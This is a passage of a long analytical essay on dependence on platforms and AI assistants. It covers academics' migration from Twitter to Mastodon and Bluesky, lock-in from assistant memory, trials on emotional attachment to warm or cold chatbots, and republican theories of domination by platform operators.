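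I find the direction of the result more convincing than the dollar amounts, partly because related evidence comes from a time when a mass exit seemed likely. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 900 American TikTok users aged 18 to 27 in January 2025, days before a legal ban was due to take effect. Participants were asked how much money they would need to give up another app. If only the participant lost TikTok, about as many valued Snapchat less as valued it more. If everyone lost it, those who valued Snapchat more outnumbered those who valued it less by 14.8 percentage points. Snapchat is mainly for messaging, so it becomes more useful if one's friends go there too. Two of the researchers hold shares in NOMO, which supplied data for the study, and one of them runs it.

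### Academics who left Twitter

Large groups sometimes try to leave. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many academics opened accounts on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that exchange posts. Wang, Koneru and Rajtmajer (2024), in *The Failed Migration of Academic Twitter*, followed 7,542 academics who had put their names on public lists so that colleagues could find them. In November 2022, 7,505 of them posted on Mastodon. By October 2023 only 2,398 were posting there, and most of those whose Twitter accounts the team could check had returned to Twitter.

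This group had done roughly what the association's members should do. They moved at about the same time and were well connected to each other on the new network. But most of the people they wanted to reach had stayed on Twitter. Users with a large presence there were more likely to drop out of Mastodon, presumably because they had more to miss. Academics on servers for their own field stayed longer than those on general servers, which fits the point about small circles. Mastodon may also have been harder to use, so network effects may not explain the whole decline.

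Bluesky, a service much like Twitter, did better, growing from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to over 25.9 million that December (*Who Belongs Together?*, 2026). Quelle, Denker and colleagues matched the Twitter profiles of 276,431 academics to Bluesky accounts and found that 18% had joined by December 2024 (*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, 2025). The share was 31.3% in the arts and humanities and 13.3% in medicine and health. Academics with many followers and posts were more likely to join, as were those who posted about politics.

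Academics also followed their contacts to Bluesky. When one contact joined, an academic's chance of joining the next day roughly doubled, though the effect faded within a week. Simple comparisons overstated this influence about tenfold, because similar people tend to react alike to the same news. Quelle and colleagues separated the two effects partly by studying what happened after Brazil suspended X (formerly Twitter) under a court order in August 2024. About 7% of the Brazilian academics in the sample joined Bluesky in the next 30 days. Academics abroad then became more likely to join if they followed several Brazilians, although the ban had not affected their own access.

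By the association's calculation, hardly anyone should move until nearly half the group has. Yet Quelle and colleagues, using a model trained on simulated migrations, estimated that 64% of moves to Bluesky were due to the influence of single contacts, and under 4% to pressure from several at once. The explanation is that most people who joined Bluesky kept their X accounts and could use both. By early 2025, only 18.6% had deleted them.

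A member who joins the new channel while keeping the old one loses no contacts and gains 0.2 for each other member who is also on the new one. If the extra effort of using both takes away 1, she comes out ahead once six others have joined, since 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. If she is the first to join, she loses 1 instead of the 39 she would lose by switching outright. In Emerson's terms, she has found a second source for what she needs, which reduces the old operator's power even if she never closes her account.

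Using two platforms at once isn't practical for everyone. One person can follow colleagues on both, but a secretary who keeps an association's list on two systems has to make every change twice, and a mistake can cause someone to miss a meeting. An operator may also make it hard to use a second service, as eBay does when it blocks users from exchanging contact details.

Most of the academics (82%) had no matching Bluesky account, so anyone who deleted X lost that route to most of their colleagues there. The ties most likely to lapse were presumably between people who knew each other only from replies to posts. Among newcomers to Bluesky, following an extra 10 percentage points of their available old contacts on the first day went with a 16% longer stay. People who were keen to begin with may have both looked up more contacts and stayed longer, so this doesn't show that reconnecting was the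 cause.

The migration also bears on Hirschman's worry about complaint. Among the topics Quelle and colleagues tested, posting about Twitter itself was one of the strongest predictors of joining Bluesky. If the academics who posted about Twitter were its critics, then its critics were the first to look elsewhere. But academics who joined Bluesky were also less likely than other academics to have become inactive on X, so most of them could still complain there.

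### What an assistant adds

People find it hard to leave a messaging platform mainly because the rest of their group uses it. An assistant can also be hard to leave because of what it has stored about them. After three years, the association's assistant may have records showing that two neighbours no longer speak, that the treasurer needs large print, and that the plumber is tired of meeting newcomers. None of this is on the member list. A new assistant would have to get it from the old one's records or ask everyone again, and would make some embarrassing mistakes in the meantime.

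The loss is smaller if the operator allows portability, meaning that users can take their data to another service, but it may not disappear. A file of old conversations doesn't contain the operator's rules for deciding which parts matter, and a different model may infer different things from the same file. This loss would build up over years, so Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, which detected no effect of memory, is weak evidence against it.

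Unlike the network effect, this obstacle to leaving can affect one person alone. Someone who uses an assistant to plan their week can leave without persuading anyone else to switch, but they have to teach a new one about their family, job and health. If they also treat the assistant as a companion, an emotional bond may make leaving even harder.

A group faces both kinds of cost. In the association's example, a complete move gains each member 46.8 − 39 = 7.8. If lost records and retraining cost each member more than that, moving leaves them worse off even when all 40 agree to go together. But if the 7.8 is a yearly gain and the cost is a one-off 10, members recover it in about 15 months. When an assistant remembers more each year, users lose more by leaving, so its operator can stay ahead of a better rival for longer without doing anything to keep them in.

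Members' habits also make it harder to leave. They learn how to phrase requests so that the assistant gets them right, and some of that knowledge is useless elsewhere. They also stop practising what the assistant does for them. When the secretary moved away, others had watched her ring round before a meeting and smooth over a quarrel about parking. After ten years with an assistant, there may be nobody left who has done either. The association could then be unable to do without an assistant, even if it changed operators every year.

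## Emotional attachment to the assistant itself

The association's members find it hard to leave their assistant because of the list, the stored records and each other, though none of them is fond of it. Emotional attachment can make a companion hard to leave even without those obstacles. A man who confides in one every night may have a brother he could ring and five rival apps on his phone, yet feel that none of them would do. In Emerson's terms, his attachment raises his investment in what the system gives him and removes the alternatives, because a substitute isn't the same thing to him.

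### Attachment, reliance and addiction

Psychologists first used the idea of attachment to describe a child's bond with a parent. An attachment figure comforts someone in distress and gives them the confidence to explore. Some researchers want to apply the same standard to software, according to *Human-AI attachment*. They would call a person attached to an AI system if the person seeks it out when upset, feels marked distress when separated from it, and consistently finds safety or comfort in it. Giving a chatbot a name and enjoying its jokes would not be enough. The best evidence would come from what people do when they are upset and both a friend and the chatbot are available, and from how they react when they lose access to the chatbot.

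People can rely on an assistant for advice without feeling attached to it, just as drivers rely on a navigation app. Someone who asks ChatGPT about a rash and then about a rent increase relies on it if they act on the answers, and depends on it only if they can't readily get advice elsewhere. Questionnaires often fail to separate this practical use from attachment. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* warns that scales of AI dependence may confuse emotional with functional dependence. For example, a student who agrees that she would struggle without her chatbot could mean that she needs it for coursework or for company.

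Behavioural addiction is a compulsion to repeat an activity despite the harm it does. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* lists the features that a diagnosis of compulsive AI use might borrow from known addictions: preoccupation, loss of control, tolerance, withdrawal and continued use despite harm. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) define tolerance as needing more of the activity to get the same effect, and withdrawal as feeling bad when it stops. Good evidence of compulsive use would include failed attempts to stop and damage to sleep, work or relationships, preferably confirmed by a clinician.

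Hours of use are a weak sign of attachment or addiction, just as they are of dependence. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that among people who use a chatbot equally often, some may be enjoying themselves, some may be seeking a little extra reassurance, and others may be relying on it to manage their emotions.

### A month with a warmer or colder model

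The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the best evidence on whether an assistant's manner causes attachment, because the team controlled how strongly the model sought a relationship with its user. They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers. At one middle layer of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, the team added a fixed list v, multiplied by a chosen strength λ:

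new representation = old representation + λv

To find v, they used thousands of pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply sought a relationship, for example through humour, simulated emotion or claims of lived experience, and the other avoided it. They adjusted v until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The trial used five strengths of v, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm). At 0 the model behaved as usual.

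A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to stop following one. When simulated users asked for a change of manner, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Participants in the main trial talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 2,028 who signed up, 1,820 finished. The team randomly assigned each person a value of λ, a topic (their own emotional life or UK policy) and a model with or without memory. Another 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session, and 86.5% of them answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The team did not randomize who got one session and who got a month. The study can therefore support causal claims about warm versus cold models, but its comparisons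 between a month and a single session are only suggestive. It had no comparison group that went without AI.

The table shows how much higher people scored with warm models (λ above 0) than with cold ones (λ below 0), on scales from 0 to 100. Every difference except the one for helpfulness is statistically significant.

| Measure | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 |
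| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Reliance on the model | +2.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Kirk and colleagues were most interested in how these scores changed. Research on addiction distinguishes liking something (enjoying it) from wanting it (being driven to continue). In the first session, people found the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because engagement ratings had fallen for the warm models and risen for the cold ones. Yet sadness at the end of the week rose by about 1.9 points a week across all the models, and slightly faster with warmer ones. Feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week, which one would not expect in a deepening friendship.

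The rise in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose both the model and a job that paid £12 an hour. Losing the job may have contributed, though pay can't explain why people with warm models were sadder than people with cold ones, since everyone earned the same rate. But participants were asked only whether they agreed that "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", and agreeing falls well short of the marked distress that the strict definition of attachment requires.

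The team also looked for signs of attachment in participants' behaviour. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the model, and 44% said goodbye. People were about twice as likely to do so after a month as after a single session, although this comparison was not randomised. On average, the warm models did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones, partly because the coldest model also got many. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest model, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at any other level of warmth.

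Attachment, enjoyment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a λ of about 0.5, and the warmest model put people off. The team estimated that the median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a λ of 0.28, so making such a model somewhat warmer would probably increase both its appeal and its users' attachment. The trial cannot show how much of this comes from warmth alone, because steering the model towards relationships also made it more likely to agree with its users.

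The topic of conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did. People who discussed their emotional lives scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than people who discussed policy, and the gap widened over the month. People could therefore come to take their problems to an assistant even if its tone is businesslike.

### One extra case in 23

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether their liking for the model and their sadness, used as a measure of wanting it, rose or fell over the month. Both rose for 45.2% and fell for 18.1%. Another 13.8% liked the model more without wanting it more. The remaining 23.0% wanted it more while liking it less, which the team treats as a possible sign that dependence is forming.

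For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person fitted this last profile, a difference of about 4.3 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 21% of people with cold models fitted the profile, compared with 25% of people with warm ones. Comparing cold models discussing policy with warm models discussing emotions gave one extra case for every 11 people, which implies that about 18% of the first group and 27% of the second fitted the profile.

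Most people who fitted the profile would therefore presumably have fitted it with a cold model too. The profile also uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose scores barely moved counts as much as one whose scores moved by thirty points. Sadness rose for 68% of participants, mostly in the last week, and the profile covers the third of them who also found the model less appealing. Some of them may have been bored with it and a little sentimental about the end. The difference between warm and cold models is better evidence than the 23.0%, because the same loose definition applied to both.

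The month of conversations had little effect on wellbeing. Emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was the same with warm and cold models (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which combined loneliness and contact with other people, did not differ detectably either (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). People who talked about their emotions ended with slightly worse emotional health than people who talked about policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. However, they were no worse off than the single-session group, while the policy group was slightly better off than that group. If the comparison with the single-session group is fair, the emotional conversations did no harm, but people could have spent the time better on something else.

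### Loneliness and time with other people

An earlier trial, by researchers at MIT and OpenAI, measured more directly how much people socialised. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended topics. Four of the researchers worked at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

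Participants ended the month slightly less lonely on average, but they socialised slightly less with other people. The team notes that either change could have come from the season or the holidays, since every group used the chatbot.

The most quoted finding is that participants who spent longer talking to ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the team adjusted for their earlier scores. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, but some spent nearly half an hour. The team assigned only a daily minimum, so something else could explain both the longer use and the worse outcomes. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more and felt lonelier by the fourth, and adjusting for their loneliness on the first day would not remove that effect.

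The comparison between voice and text has a similar weakness, even though the team randomly assigned people to each. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same length of time, those with a voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text, although these advantages faded with heavier use. But having a voice also made people use ChatGPT for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice, 4.4 with text), so voice and text users with equal usage time may differ in other ways.

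The most human-like version did not produce the most attachment in either trial. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at moderate warmth, and Fang and colleagues found less emotional dependence with the expressive voice than with text. Neither trial found that daily conversations with a chatbot improved people's social lives. In both trials, attachment was associated with seeing the chatbot as a friend. Warm models moved people's views of the chatbot 14 points towards "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and the ChatGPT users who saw it as a friend were more dependent on it and socialised less.

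The two trials seem to disagree about the effect of personal topics. Kirk and colleagues found that discussing them increased reliance, while Fang and colleagues found slightly less emotional dependence among people assigned to discuss them. But Kirk's trial compared personal topics with policy debates, and Fang's compared them with whatever people felt like discussing. Reliance and emotional dependence are also different outcomes, since someone may act on a chatbot's advice without being upset when it is unavailable.

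There is also evidence that companions help lonely people. Khazanah Research Institute cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. *Human 2.0?* summarises a study in which researchers interviewed 21 users of the companion app Replika and read posts about it. Users said the app was always available and made them less lonely, but could also be addictive.

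These reports may be compatible with the trials. A conversation can cheer someone up for an evening without making them less lonely a month later. Kirk and colleagues saw something similar. People's moods improved more after they talked to a warm model than to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, but the benefit shrank over the month and had no visible effect on emotional health.

Both trials also recruited fairly ordinary adults, so they could easily have missed a benefit to the loneliest. If a warm model improved the social health of the most isolated 5% by half a standard deviation and did nothing for anyone else, the average would rise by only 0.025 standard deviations, too little for Kirk and colleagues to detect. A trial of only isolated people would be much more informative about them.

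Surveys can't settle whether AI companions make people lonelier, because loneliness may be the reason people use them. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* cites a study of Danish high-school students in which those who talked to chatbots as they would to a friend were lonelier than non-users and felt less supported.

### What people write about their own use

Many of the more alarming accounts of dependence come from users themselves. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of British Columbia (UBC), compares 334 Reddit posts with six components of behavioural addiction. It describes users who become absorbed in role-play, users who treat a chatbot as a companion, and users who keep asking one question after another. Those in the last group may have no feelings for the chatbot.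 UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* suggests that design is partly to blame, because chatbots grant almost any request instantly and with little effort from the user.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) examines Reddit posts that seemed to come from teenagers. The Drexel University researchers began with 895,600 posts from 260 communities and ended with quotations from 3,930. The young users wrote about finding comfort, exploring who they were and rehearsing difficult conversations, but also about neglecting schoolwork and using an AI companion in place of people. They felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

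Such posts are good evidence that these experiences occur and of what they are like, but they can't show how common the experiences are. People who use a companion for a month and lose interest rarely write about it, while someone who keeps deleting and reinstalling an app may want advice from strangers. The Drexel team's filter also gave extra weight to posts that combined words for attachment with words for distress, and the team then told a language model to look for quotations about dependence and difficulty stopping. This is a sensible way to study such problems, but the sample will contain many of them however rare they are among users.

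The researchers also didn't know how old the writers were, so they used a language model to infer age from clues such as mentions of exams and parents. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95% of those the model labelled as relevant to teenagers matched the reference label, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have found. Posts also can't show whether the chatbot caused the trouble, since a teenager who stops seeing friends and talks to a companion all night may already have been depressed.

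### Whether "addiction" is the right word

Supporters of the term point out that people can be addicted without taking a drug. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* argues that chatbots share several features with known behavioural addictions, including constant availability, quick personal feedback and little risk of rejection. According to *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5-TR, includes gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder for further study, while the World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling and gaming disorders. Neither manual has a diagnosis for chatbot use.

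Critics think researchers have been too quick to use the word "addiction". Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, reject "ChatGPT addiction" as a category, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge the critics' complaint that there is too little evidence of impairment. Part of the problem is how researchers measure dependence. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* found that five of eight studies of emotional dependence on AI used frameworks from addiction research. A questionnaire built on such a framework can make almost any strong interest look a little like addiction. For example, keen gardeners may think about their gardens at work, spend more time on them every year and feel restless in winter, which resemble the preoccupation, tolerance and withdrawal seen in addiction.

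The wider literature is too weak to settle the matter. *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* (Yan, 2026) reviewed 51 publications on trust, attachment and dependence in conversational AI. Of the 22 that reported original data, Yan judged the evidence weaker in 16 and moderate in six. Yan did not keep full search records and selected and graded the publications alone, so another reviewer might have graded some differently.

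Distress when a companion disappears is also ambiguous. It could be withdrawal, but *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* notes that it may be an expected response to suddenly losing a source of support. Grief when a friend moves abroad, for example, is not considered a symptom. To tell the difference, researchers would have to find out whether users had tried to cut down and failed, and how their use was harming them, if at all.

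On present evidence, "addiction" seems to describe some individuals fairly, but not users in general. Even people who regularly use companions mostly do so in moderation. In a survey of 404 regular users described in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, only 15% used a companion daily and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. Kirk and colleagues did not test whether people had lost control or come to harm, so the profile they identified does not show addiction either.

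A user can depend on an AI companion without being addicted to it. A widow who talks to one for twenty minutes after supper, sleeps well and sees her daughter on Sundays has no disorder. But if nothing else would fill those twenty minutes, she depends on the companion, and therefore on its operator.

### Attachment to one companion or to any

How much she depends on that operator depends partly on whether another companion would do. *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* argues that a technically comparable assistant may not feel like the same companion. It proposes studying how well people adapt to losing a particular AI relationship, separately from how strong the bond is or how much they need AI in general. The editorial also describes a 15-item attachment scale, tested on 1,259 people, that separately measures feeling close to an AI system, using it in place of people, and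 thinking that one owes it respect. Someone could score high on closeness and still adapt quickly to a new companion.

A little evidence suggests that some of the bond can transfer to another chatbot. Hwang and colleagues asked 110 people who already had AI companions to chat once a week with a generic chatbot. At first they saw it quite differently from their own companions, but from the third week their impressions of the two began to converge. Perhaps people bring much of the relationship with them, including what they confide and how they expect a companion to respond. However, the study lasted only four weeks, and participants could return to their own companions after each session. Seeing two chatbots similarly is also easier than accepting one as a replacement for the other.

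The kind of product probably also affects how attached users become. In one study reported by Harvard, Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. People who already wanted a close bond may have chosen Replika for that reason. Still, if many closely attached users would accept no substitute, a better or cheaper rival would do little to restrain Replika's operator.

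## Domination: the argument that dependence on unchecked power is a loss of freedom

Someone who uses an AI assistant seems to depend on a thing, as they would on a staircase or a telephone, and Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that kind of dependence did no harm to liberty. In *Emile* (1762), his book on education, he wrote that dependence on things comes from nature, while dependence on people comes from society and corrupts masters and servants alike. A boy who can't climb a wall, for example, isn't obeying anyone's order. Rousseau's remedy was law that no individual's will could bend, which would make dependence on people like dependence on things.

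The association's members may feel that its assistant is as fixed as a staircase, but the company behind it can change it at any time. The members therefore depend on what people at that company decide, which is the kind of dependence Rousseau feared.

### The kindly master

Political theorists known as republicans (the name comes from ancient Rome, not the American party) have built a theory of freedom on a similar worry. The best known of them, the philosopher Philip Pettit, was responding to the liberal view, made famous by Isaiah Berlin, that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them.

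The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes the standard counterexample to the view that freedom is the absence of interference, a slave whose good-natured master mostly leaves him alone. On that view, the slave has a good deal of freedom, and he gains more as he learns to read his master's moods and stay on his good side. Republicans find this absurd because, although he is better off than the slave of a cruel master, his own master could still have him whipped tomorrow.

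*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) quotes Pettit's definition, on which one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, at will and with impunity, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Pettit compares choices to doors, and holds that freedom requires both that the doors be open and that no doorkeeper could shut, jam or hide one without much difficulty or penalty. An operator that decides whom a newcomer meets is almost literally a doorkeeper.

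Interference doesn't dominate people who control it. In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him not to return it without 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. When Bob refuses her, he is following her instructions. By the same reasoning, a user who sets up a filter to hide her ex-husband's messages loses no freedom when it hides them.

The political theorist Frank Lovett (2009) made the conditions more explicit in *Domination and Distributive Justice*, which roughly defines domination as arbitrary power over people who depend on whoever holds it. His early theory required dependence (the weaker party can't easily leave), an imbalance of power, and arbitrariness. He counts power as arbitrary if no effective rules, known to everyone concerned, reliably constrain it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he later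 dropped the imbalance requirement after Andreas Schmidt pointed out that two equally fast gunslingers are each at the other's mercy. The change hardly matters for operators and their users, whose power is far from equal.

### The argument

Applied to intermediaries, the republican argument has four premises:

1. People who need a channel to keep ties they value depend on its operator.
2. The operator can alter or cut those ties at its discretion.
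3. The users do not control that discretion.
4. Subjection to such a power is a loss of freedom, even if nobody ever uses it.

If all four are true, the users are to that extent unfree. Domination comes in degrees, and forty neighbours with a scheduling assistant are not slaves. Pettit's rule-of-thumb test is whether people can look others in the eye without the fear or deference that a power to interfere might inspire. The association's members would pass easily, since none of them flatters the operator or worries about displeasing it. People who rely on a large platform to be heard may not. Aytac (2022) suggests in *Digital Domination* that they fail because they must take care not to offend the company's moderators.

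The conclusion can also be true even if users are much better off than before. Aytac compares a platform to a creditor. A loan gives the debtor new options, but it can also give the creditor power over him, and the new options don't cancel that power.

### Whether users can leave

Adam Smith noticed that a tradesman with a thousand customers owes something to all of them but is not wholly dependent on any one of them. Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, builds a market-friendly republicanism on this observation, arguing that the best protection against arbitrary power is being able to choose among many partners and leave an unsatisfactory one. Where competition works this well, people hardly need to complain. If the association could take its list to any of ten equally good assistants, its members would not depend on any of the ten operators, and the domination argument would fail at its first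 step, the claim that they are dependent.

But Smith's tradesman is the seller, and on the internet the operator is usually the one in his position, because it needs each group far less than the group needs it. Taylor doesn't assume that markets will fix this on their own. For workers, he recommends competition law and grants of capital so that they can afford to quit. Money is less help to someone leaving a group's main channel, because a grant could pay for her new assistant but wouldn't bring her 39 neighbours along.

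Oldenbourg (2024), in *Digital freedom and corporate power in social media*, accepts that users could escape domination by leaving and asks why they don't. One reason he gives is the network effect, which the students' answers about TikTok and Instagram support. The other is that companies design their services to weaken self-control and encourage people to want to present themselves there, so that users comply willingly. This second reason is harder to establish, because someone who posts holiday photographs every week may have lost some self-control or may just enjoy sharing them.

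Leaving is always possible but always has drawbacks, so the argument needs a way to say when they are too great. Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, discusses a test by the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who was writing about workers. Cohen thought an alternative is unacceptable if it is worse than what one has and particularly bad. For the association, leaving means a few weekends of knocking on doors. That is worse than staying but not particularly bad, so its dependence is mild.

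By contrast, the members of a support group for a rare illness may be scattered over ten countries and know each other only by screen names. If they left the platform, they might lose the only people who understand what they are going through. Bryan also cites Serena Olsaretti's suggestion that an option is unacceptable if it means sacrificing a basic need. If company is a basic need, these members have no acceptable alternative to staying. The claim about dependence is therefore plausible for some platforms that are people's main channel to each other, but false for the many platforms that people could drop without losing anyone.

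### What an operator can do to a tie

Pettit's account of interference is broad enough to cover what an operator can do to a friendship, even though no company can end one by decree. Running over someone's bicycle removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding it after a repair, and persuading a gullible owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents it. An operator can likewise remove an option by deleting a member's account, replace one by starting to charge for messages to a neighbour, or misrepresent one by summarising a friendly note so that it reads as cold.

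Hamilton explains that Pettit counts something as unjust interference only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. Taking the last seat on a train doesn't qualify, even if a stranger was hoping for it. A software fault that wipes half the association's list doesn't qualify either, although the members lose as much as they would if the operator had wiped it on purpose. Domination depends on the operator's power to do so.

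A better objection is that an operator who withdraws a service has merely stopped helping. A man who stops giving his neighbour lifts to church hasn't interfered with her, and a company that closes a free app is arguably in the same position. Aytac quotes Pettit's reply that someone who controls the resources another person needs for a choice has uncontrolled power over that choice. Others think republicans must extend their theory to cover such cases. Tom O'Shea, writing about medicine, describes an "assistive arbitrary power" over patients who can't get about unless somebody chooses to drive them.

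Whether stopping help counts as interference seems to depend on whether the person still has alternatives. The driver has little power over his neighbour while she can still take the bus. If the bus route closed because everyone was getting lifts, he would have real power over her, even if he had only ever been kind. An operator can gain power over a group in the same way, as members throw out their address books and forget how to run a meeting.

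### Who controls the operator

Operators have contracts with their users and must obey laws on personal data, consumer rights and competition. Suppose a law also obliged them to give ninety days' notice before closing an account and to hand over a usable copy of any membership list. Republican theorists disagree about why this would help. For Lovett, the law would make the operator's power less arbitrary simply because it is a known and reliable constraint. For Pettit, the people subject to a power must share control over it, so the law's value would depend largely on whether the members, as citizens, had a say in it.

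Lovett's version is easier to apply, but it has an awkward consequence. In his early work, he accepted that even apartheid might cease to be domination if its officials strictly followed published rules. He thought it would still be oppressive, but he considered oppression a different wrong. Anyone who finds this hard to accept will want users to have some influence on the rules as well as being able to read them.

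Aytac doubts that state regulation is enough. Laws on online speech use contestable terms such as "hate speech", so the companies that apply them keep a lot of discretion. If lawmakers are more precise and penalise companies for leaving banned posts up, companies may remove too much. Technology also changes faster than legislation. These are good points about moderation, Aytac's subject, but they apply less to a duty to hand over a list, because a court can easily tell whether a company has done so. A duty to arrange fair introductions, however, would be as vague as a ban on hate speech.

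Consent is a weaker check than law. Aytac and Lazar both give it little weight where people have no real alternative. Even someone who happily accepts an operator's discretion is still subject to it.

Complaining does more to check an operator's power, but only if the operator must respond. Aytac mentions that Twitter suspended the account of Lawyers for Civil Rights, a Boston non-profit, in 2020 after the group posted support for Black Lives Matter. Aytac considers even an appeals body such as Facebook's Oversight Board inadequate, because it still depends on the goodwill of the company's executives, whereas Pettit wants people's means of contesting power to be unconditional.

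Andrea's arrangement with Bob suggests that for real control, members would need to be able to write the rule for introductions, check whether the assistant follows it, and get some remedy if it doesn't. Few users of any large service can do all of this today. The claim that users lack control is therefore mostly true, but the lack results from arrangements that companies and governments made and could change.

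### Power that nobody uses

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the idea that unused power by itself makes anyone unfree. On their view, as Moen summarises it, you are free to do something as long as nobody prevents you, even if somebody could. Goldwater notes that Carter and Kramer accept the implication for the kindly master's slave, whose exposure to interference is then a matter of probability that depends on the facts about his master.

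This view can still fault an operator that has done nothing yet. If there is a 1% chance each year that the operator will cut the association off, the chance over ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If a new owner raises the yearly chance to 5%, the ten-year chance rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A liberal can say that the sale reduced the members' expected freedom, although nobody has touched the list. Liberals can also explain what is wrong with having to flatter the powerful. A woman who must praise the doorkeeper to get in can't both enter and speak her mind, although she could do either one alone.

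The two sides disagree when the probabilities are equal. Two operators might each be only 1% likely to cut the association off, one because its manager is decent and the other because a court would stop it. Carter and Kramer have no reason to think the members are freer with one than with the other. A republican thinks they are freer with the second, because only the decent manager can do as he pleases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of republicanism, the aim is to reduce the master's power over others, not to improve his character.

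In practice, republicans and liberals disagree less than it seems. Decent managers retire and companies change hands, so over ten or twenty years the court will usually also be more likely to protect users than a manager's decency. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, allows that the two sides may reach the same judgements about freedom, either because they are describing one phenomenon or two that tend to occur together. They would disagree about policy mainly where a risk was tiny and the safeguard expensive.

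Republicans also have trouble with cases where probability seems to be what matters. Ian Shapiro imagines a playground bully who could beat up any of the smaller children but is known to attack only the black ones. It seems odd to say that he dominates the white children just as much. Similarly, if an operator could suspend any user but suspends only its critics, the critics have a complaint that other users lack. A republican can reply that the critics suffer another wrong besides domination, but then domination can't be the only thing worth measuring.

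A further worry is that the theory implies that domination is everywhere, since any thirty neighbours could gang up on the thirty-first. Lovett answers that a group has the relevant power only if its members have already worked out how to act together, or are about to. Students could in theory chase their professor off campus, but none of them expects the others to join in. The diners in an expensive restaurant, by contrast, can count on each other and the staff to remove a homeless man who comes in to use the toilet. Because an operator has staff, a chain of command and a delete button, it has the relevant power too.

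On balance, users can reasonably complain about power an operator has not used if the operator could easily use it and they would have no remedy. The complaint is more serious the more users stand to lose and, as liberals argue, the more likely they are to lose it.

### Domination without a dominator

So far this section has treated the operator as the one who dominates. Some theorists think social arrangements can dominate people even when no particular person does. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Gädeke (2019) argues that a bare capacity to interfere is too broad a test for domination. Suppose a man who has just escaped from slavery robs an elderly slave owner at knifepoint. He can briefly do what he likes to the slave owner, but it would be strange to call the robber the dominator, because law and custom still treat him as property. Gädeke concludes that domination depends on a social order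 that gives people unequal standing.

Alex Gourevitch reached a related view by studying nineteenth-century American labour reformers. A worker can leave any particular employer, but someone without land or tools must work for somebody. The owners of land and tools therefore have power over workers as a group, even before they hire anyone. Similarly, a mother who moves to a new town may find that the school, the football club and her building all organise through apps. Even if five companies offer such apps and she can switch between them, she can't refuse them all without cutting her family off from local life.

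Bryan goes further and argues that even people with decent alternatives may not be independent, because they may still need other people's permission or cooperation to produce anything. This argument applies only partly to friendship. Making steel requires access to a mill, but the mother can still talk to other parents at the school gate.

Pettit and Lovett reply that being dominated means having a master. In their view, laws, markets and customs give people power over each other but don't dominate anyone themselves. Lovett imagines an island whose slave owners repent and sail away. The people they leave behind may go hungry for years, but nobody dominates them any longer. Similarly, if every operator closed tomorrow, many people would lose touch with friends, which would be a misfortune and possibly an injustice, but operators would no longer control their access to those friends.

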